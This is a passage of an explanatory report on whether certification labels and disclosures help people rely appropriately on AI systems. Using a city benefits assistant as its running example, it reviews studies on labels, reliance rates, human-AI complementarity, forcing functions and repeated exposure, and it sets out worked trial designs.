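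The strong effect is unsurprising because, besides the label, participants saw only a picture, a brand logo and sometimes a slogan, all for products that did not exist. Pfeuffer assigned the grades at random and deliberately did not explain how a product would earn each one. The experiment therefore shows that people understand a traffic-light label and respond to it, but not that it leads them to better products.

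The more useful finding is that people rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light. Pfeuffer had found the same pattern in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), in which 102 people saw labels for data security and privacy. Its participants rated the unlabelled products before they saw any labels, so they may have chosen a middling rating for lack of a better option. The newer study mixed labelled and unlabelled products, and people still did not treat a missing label as a bad sign. These are averages, however, and ratings of unlabelled products varied widely, so some people may have been suspicious of them and others not at all.

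The earlier study also compared traffic-light labels with written labels that gave the same information. People trusted products with written labels more, but would pay more for products with traffic-light labels. A provider that can choose the format may therefore gain some trust without improving the product.

### What this means for voluntary schemes

If buyers treat an unlabelled product as average, providers with poor products have no reason to seek a label. Suppose three rival benefits assistants would earn low, middle and high grades. Cities would pay $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000 a year for them if they knew the grades, and $100,000 for an ungraded assistant. Certification costs $5,000 a year.

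| Grade the assistant would earn | Income after the fee, with a label | Income without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Middle | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| High | $115,000 | $100,000 |

Only the best provider would apply for a label, and a city that bought the worst assistant would pay $20,000 too much. Warier buyers would realise that the two unlabelled assistants were worth only $90,000 on average. If they offered no more than that, the middle provider would do better to apply, because it would keep $95,000. The worst assistant would then be the only one without a label, and buyers could infer its grade. A voluntary scheme can therefore expose poor products, but only if buyers are suspicious of a missing label, and on average Pfeuffer's participants were not.

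A seal with no grades has a similar problem, because a buyer who doesn't see one can't tell whether the product failed, the provider never applied or the scheme is too new for many providers to have joined. Pfeuffer concludes that the law should require graded labels for AI products. This would make missing labels much rarer, but Pfeuffer also thinks objective criteria for assigning the grades don't exist yet. People in the experiment responded strongly to grades with no real basis, so a compulsory label with poor criteria could mislead buyers just as strongly.

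Many competing labels would make things worse. One person interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues compared AI with organic food, which now has so many labels that shoppers can hardly tell them apart. A city can avoid some of these problems by naming one scheme in its tender and asking every bidder to provide the certificate or explain why it doesn't have one.

### More trust or better reliance

These experiments measured how much people trusted a product, how much they would pay for it or how much money they would give it to invest. Higher figures are an improvement only if the product is good enough to justify them. For example, a seal could persuade caseworkers to follow an assistant's answers on all 500 questions when they would otherwise use their own judgement.

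| Assistant with the seal | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits assistant, 92% accurate | 425 | 460 |
| A worse assistant, 70% accurate | 425 | 350 |

A survey could find the same rise in trust in both cases. None of the experiments could have distinguished the two cases, because the systems were imaginary and gave no answers for participants to check. FinBot's certificate had no bearing on its gains and losses, and the grades shown for the fridges were unrelated to how the fridges performed.

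Even a deserved seal could slightly reduce accuracy, because caseworkers who now use their own judgement on disability questions might be reassured enough to follow the assistant on those too.

To test whether a seal improves reliance, researchers would need at least two working systems, one of which is more accurate and earns the seal on a fair test. They could then show the seal to some users of the better system and hide it from others. Each user would answer a question, see the system's answer and then make a final decision, with a rulebook available and some reward for being right. Some of the system's answers would have to be wrong so that users had errors to catch.

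The researchers would count how often users followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones. If the seal increased both, it would have made users less critical, though their overall accuracy might still rise because most of the answers were right. If it led users to follow only the right answers more often, it would have made their reliance more appropriate. Another group could see an undeserved seal on the worse system, which would show how much harm a careless certifier can do. The researchers should also record how often users open the rulebook, because a seal might lead them to stop checking.

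Researchers could run a simpler test with buyers by giving purchasing officers descriptions of several real systems, with and without certificates, and seeing whether the certificates helped them choose the more accurate one. Tausch and colleagues also recommend studying professional buyers, who may understand what a certificate or a proof covers better than the public does.

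## Testing before release whether users rely on the system appropriately

A provider or buyer can test whether a disclosure works by having real users try the system and counting how often they follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones. In most such experiments, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Disclosure alone seldom eliminates this shortfall. Asking people to answer before they see the system's answer, telling them where the system fails, and passing them the questions on which its confidence is low can each help, but these measures take extra time or annoy users.

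### A test the benefits office could run

Suppose the city wants to know whether the assistant's warning on disability questions improves caseworkers' decisions. It recruits 40 of the caseworkers who will use the assistant and randomly splits them into two groups of 20. Both groups see the assistant's answers, but only one sees the warning.

Each caseworker gets 50 real questions chosen at random. For each question, they give their own answer, see the assistant's, and then give a final answer. The assistant will be wrong on about four of the 50, so about 80 of each group's 1,000 decisions will involve wrong advice. Gosciak and colleagues report that the Los Angeles caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question, so answering 50 questions twice might take an hour.

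Eighty wrong answers are too few to compare the groups precisely, so each caseworker gets ten extra questions that the assistant answered wrongly in its original test. The wrong answers shown should be the assistant's real errors, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The city should ask these questions last and analyse them separately, because the assistant is right on only 77% of the combined 60 questions, which might make caseworkers warier than they would be at work.

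Researchers often accept an unrealistically high error rate in these tests to save time. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants that an AI was 90% accurate but showed them one that was right 73% of the time, because a task with a realistic error rate would have been too long.

The test should also resemble the job. Caseworkers should have access to the rulebook, and the software should record whether they use it. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, so their trial could not measure whether people checked the answers they were given. The format of the questions also matters. The chatbot that inspired the trial correctly answered 85% of multiple-choice questions, but 76% of a sample that the researchers made open-ended. The city shouldn't tell caseworkers during the test which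 answers were right unless it plans to do so at work, because feedback changes how people follow advice.

Asking caseworkers for a first answer makes them think before they see the advice. If the finished product shows the assistant's answer immediately, the test may make them look more careful than they will be in practice. Adding a small group that sees the assistant's answers immediately would show any difference in final accuracy.

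### Two rates

The first answer is necessary because a right final answer can come about in different ways. A caseworker who agrees with right advice may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases in which the user and the AI disagree and one of them is right. They define two rates:

relative AI reliance = right advice adopted ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right

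relative self-reliance = wrong advice resisted ÷ all cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong

The table applies them to one group's 1,000 decisions. It assumes yes-or-no questions, independent errors, and caseworkers who never change an answer that matches the assistant's.

| Caseworker's first answer | Assistant's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 782 | 782 |
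| Wrong | Right | 138 | 97 |
| Right | Wrong | 68 | 34 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 913 |

Relative AI reliance is 97 out of 138, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 34 out of 68, or 0.50. The final accuracy of 91.3% is above the caseworkers' own 85% but below the assistant's 92%. To beat the assistant without adopting any more right advice, caseworkers would have to resist 42 of the 68 wrong answers instead of 34.

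The second rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 38% to 62%. The extra questions would narrow it, because caseworkers would be right at first on about 170 of the 200. If the warning raised the rate from 50% to 65%, the difference would be hard to distinguish from chance with 68 cases per group but fairly clear with 170. Answers from the same caseworker tend to resemble each other, so the true margins of error are somewhat wider.

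A tester needs to measure both how often users follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice, because anything that makes users more trusting tends to raise the first rate and lower the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with explanations that used examples. A single score that combines the two rates can hide it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%), so the gain was not evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

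Schemmer and colleagues got a better result when they asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, though the increase was only just significant, and relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. The AI was wrong on half the reviews the researchers chose, compared with 14% normally.

Questionnaires can't replace counts of how often users follow the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's own ratings of their reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Users' confidence can mislead as well. In a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, seeing an AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. An explanation then made people more confident but no more accurate.

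### People and AI together

A result between the caseworkers' accuracy and the assistant's is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

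Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, as the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

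These averages cover very different tasks, but they suggest that the city's caseworkers will do worse with the assistant than the assistant would alone. The 2024 analysis found such losses when the AI was more accurate than the people and when the task was to choose between answers rather than create something, and both conditions apply here. A provider that reports only an improvement over unaided caseworkers hasn't shown that aided caseworkers match the assistant alone, which is harder to achieve. That comparison matters less if the law or the office requires a person to decide anyway.

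### Relying too little, or on the wrong answers

The caseworkers get 913 answers right, fewer than they could. They may follow the assistant too seldom or too often overall, or they may follow it on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems by calculating what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information.

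If caseworkers also said whether they were sure of their first answer, the 206 disagreements in which one side was right might divide as follows.

| Caseworker's first answer | Disagreements | Assistant right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Sure | 56 | 18 | 38 |

Someone who had to use one source for every question would choose the assistant and get 920 right, which is the baseline. A rational person would follow the assistant when unsure and their own judgement when sure. Including the 782 questions that both got right, this would give 782 + 120 + 38 = 940 correct answers, which is the benchmark.

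The caseworkers followed the assistant in 131 of the 206 disagreements, but the rational person would follow it in 150. A rational person who could follow it only 131 times would choose all of those cases from the unsure group and get about 929 answers right. The caseworkers therefore lost about 11 right answers by relying on the assistant too little (940 − 929) and about 16 by following it on the wrong questions (929 − 913). Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the difference of 20 right answers between the baseline and the benchmark.

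The two losses need different remedies. Caseworkers who rely too little on the assistant may need to see its accuracy next to their own, while those who follow it when it is wrong need help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school entrance questions in which the original researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People followed it slightly too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the best possible combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. A buyer can calculate this potential gain after a small pilot, before paying for a full trial.

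The benchmark depends on what information the tester counts as available to the person. Someone who knew in hindsight whose answer was right on each question could get 988 right, missing only the 12 that both the person and the system got wrong. Guo and colleagues treat that kind of figure as an upper limit and calculate a lower figure by grouping similar cases.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion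 immediately, with an explanation.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing functions made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people with forcing functions did about five points worse than those who used the AI without them. Forcing functions may therefore be most useful where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

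Participants found the system more complex with forcing functions. The functions were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort. Participants who trusted the AI more or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

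A 30-second wait on each of the office's 2,000 questions each week would also add up to almost 17 hours. The office could limit the wait to questions that the assistant is likely to get wrong, or where a wrong answer would cause a client to lose her benefits.

### Telling people where the system fails

Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of an AI's typical failures with 225 people, who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. When an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, some participants saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The results are weaker than the summary by Blanchard and colleagues suggests. People with the AI and the notes did better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. They did not do significantly better than people who had the AI alone on any of the three tasks.

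The notes helped most clearly when people had to tell apart two kinds of woodpecker. People could do this on their own, but many accepted the AI's wrong answers unless a note warned them. On hotel reviews, the notes did not help people correct the AI's errors, probably because people did not know what else to answer. Each review had only two possible answers, so people could have scored 80% on the group where the AI did worst by choosing the opposite of its answer.

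Cabrera and colleagues recommend descriptions that are short, cover only common or serious failures, and tell people how to respond. "Often misses deductions for disabled clients, so check the list of deductions" meets these criteria better than "75% accurate on disability".

The second half of that message probably matters more. Out of 1,000 questions, 80 are about disability. If caseworkers treat these like any others, they get about 66 right. If a warning led them to ignore the assistant and use their own judgement, they would get 68 right. If it led them to look up the rule, and they were then 95% accurate, they would get 76 right. A test that recorded only how often they rejected the assistant's answers might not show this difference.

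### Sending uncertain questions to people

Another approach is to let the system handle the questions on which it is confident and give the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having an AI and people check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

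Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. The 89.3% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff that worked best on the same sentences.

The benefits office could similarly withhold the assistant's answer on the fifth of questions where it is least confident, and show the caseworker only the relevant rules. If looking up a rule takes five minutes, 400 such questions a week would take about 33 hours. This would help only if caseworkers did better than the assistant on those questions. If caseworkers stopped reading the other answers, nobody would catch the assistant's confident mistakes.

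### Repeating the test after weeks of use

Users may behave differently once they are used to the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such systems addressed this possibility. They distinguish the immediate effect of first getting help, the habituation effect of having used it for a while, and the skilling effect, which is how well people do without help after getting used to it.

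Suppose caseworkers who have never used the assistant are right 85% of the time, and those who have just started using it are right 91.3% of the time. After eight weeks, users are right 89.3% of the time with the assistant and 83% without it. The immediate effect is a gain of 6.3 percentage points, while the habituation effect (the change in accuracy with the assistant) and the skilling effect (the change without it) are each a loss of 2 points. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect.

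Habituation can also raise accuracy while making users less careful. If caseworkers came to accept every answer, their accuracy would match the assistant's 92%, but their relative self-reliance would fall to zero, and nobody would notice if an update made the assistant worse.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all three effects by giving some people the system throughout, giving others no access, and starting or stopping access for the rest at different times. They advise against switching the system on and off at random from one decision to the next, because what people learn with it affects how they decide without it. A small office could instead compare new users with experienced ones every few months and ask the experienced ones to answer some questions without the assistant.

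How much people use a system, and how it affects them, can change over time. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. Jain and colleagues found that as people got better at checking facts, the AI's search results stopped helping them, and showing them its verdicts became harmful.

### Choosing a mechanism for each decision

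The table matches the ways of giving assurance to four decisions that the city and its caseworkers have to make.

| Decision | Most useful mechanism | What it should include | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a system | Performance figures, with a system certificate if one exists | Accuracy with its margin of error, the test conditions and the scope of the certificate | Test the system on a sample of the city's own questions. |
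| Allowing it for a task | A system card | Results for each type of question, known failures and uses to avoid | Run a trial with caseworkers and calculate both reliance rates. |
| Acting on one answer | A confidence report, with warnings about known weak spots | A calibrated figure and a link to the relevant rule | Count how many answers are right at each confidence level, and how often caseworkers open the link. |
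| Noticing that it has changed | Dated performance figures, with surveillance checks if the system has a certificate | Advance notice of updates and a date for the next test | Grade a sample of live answers every month, and repeat the trial after major updates. |
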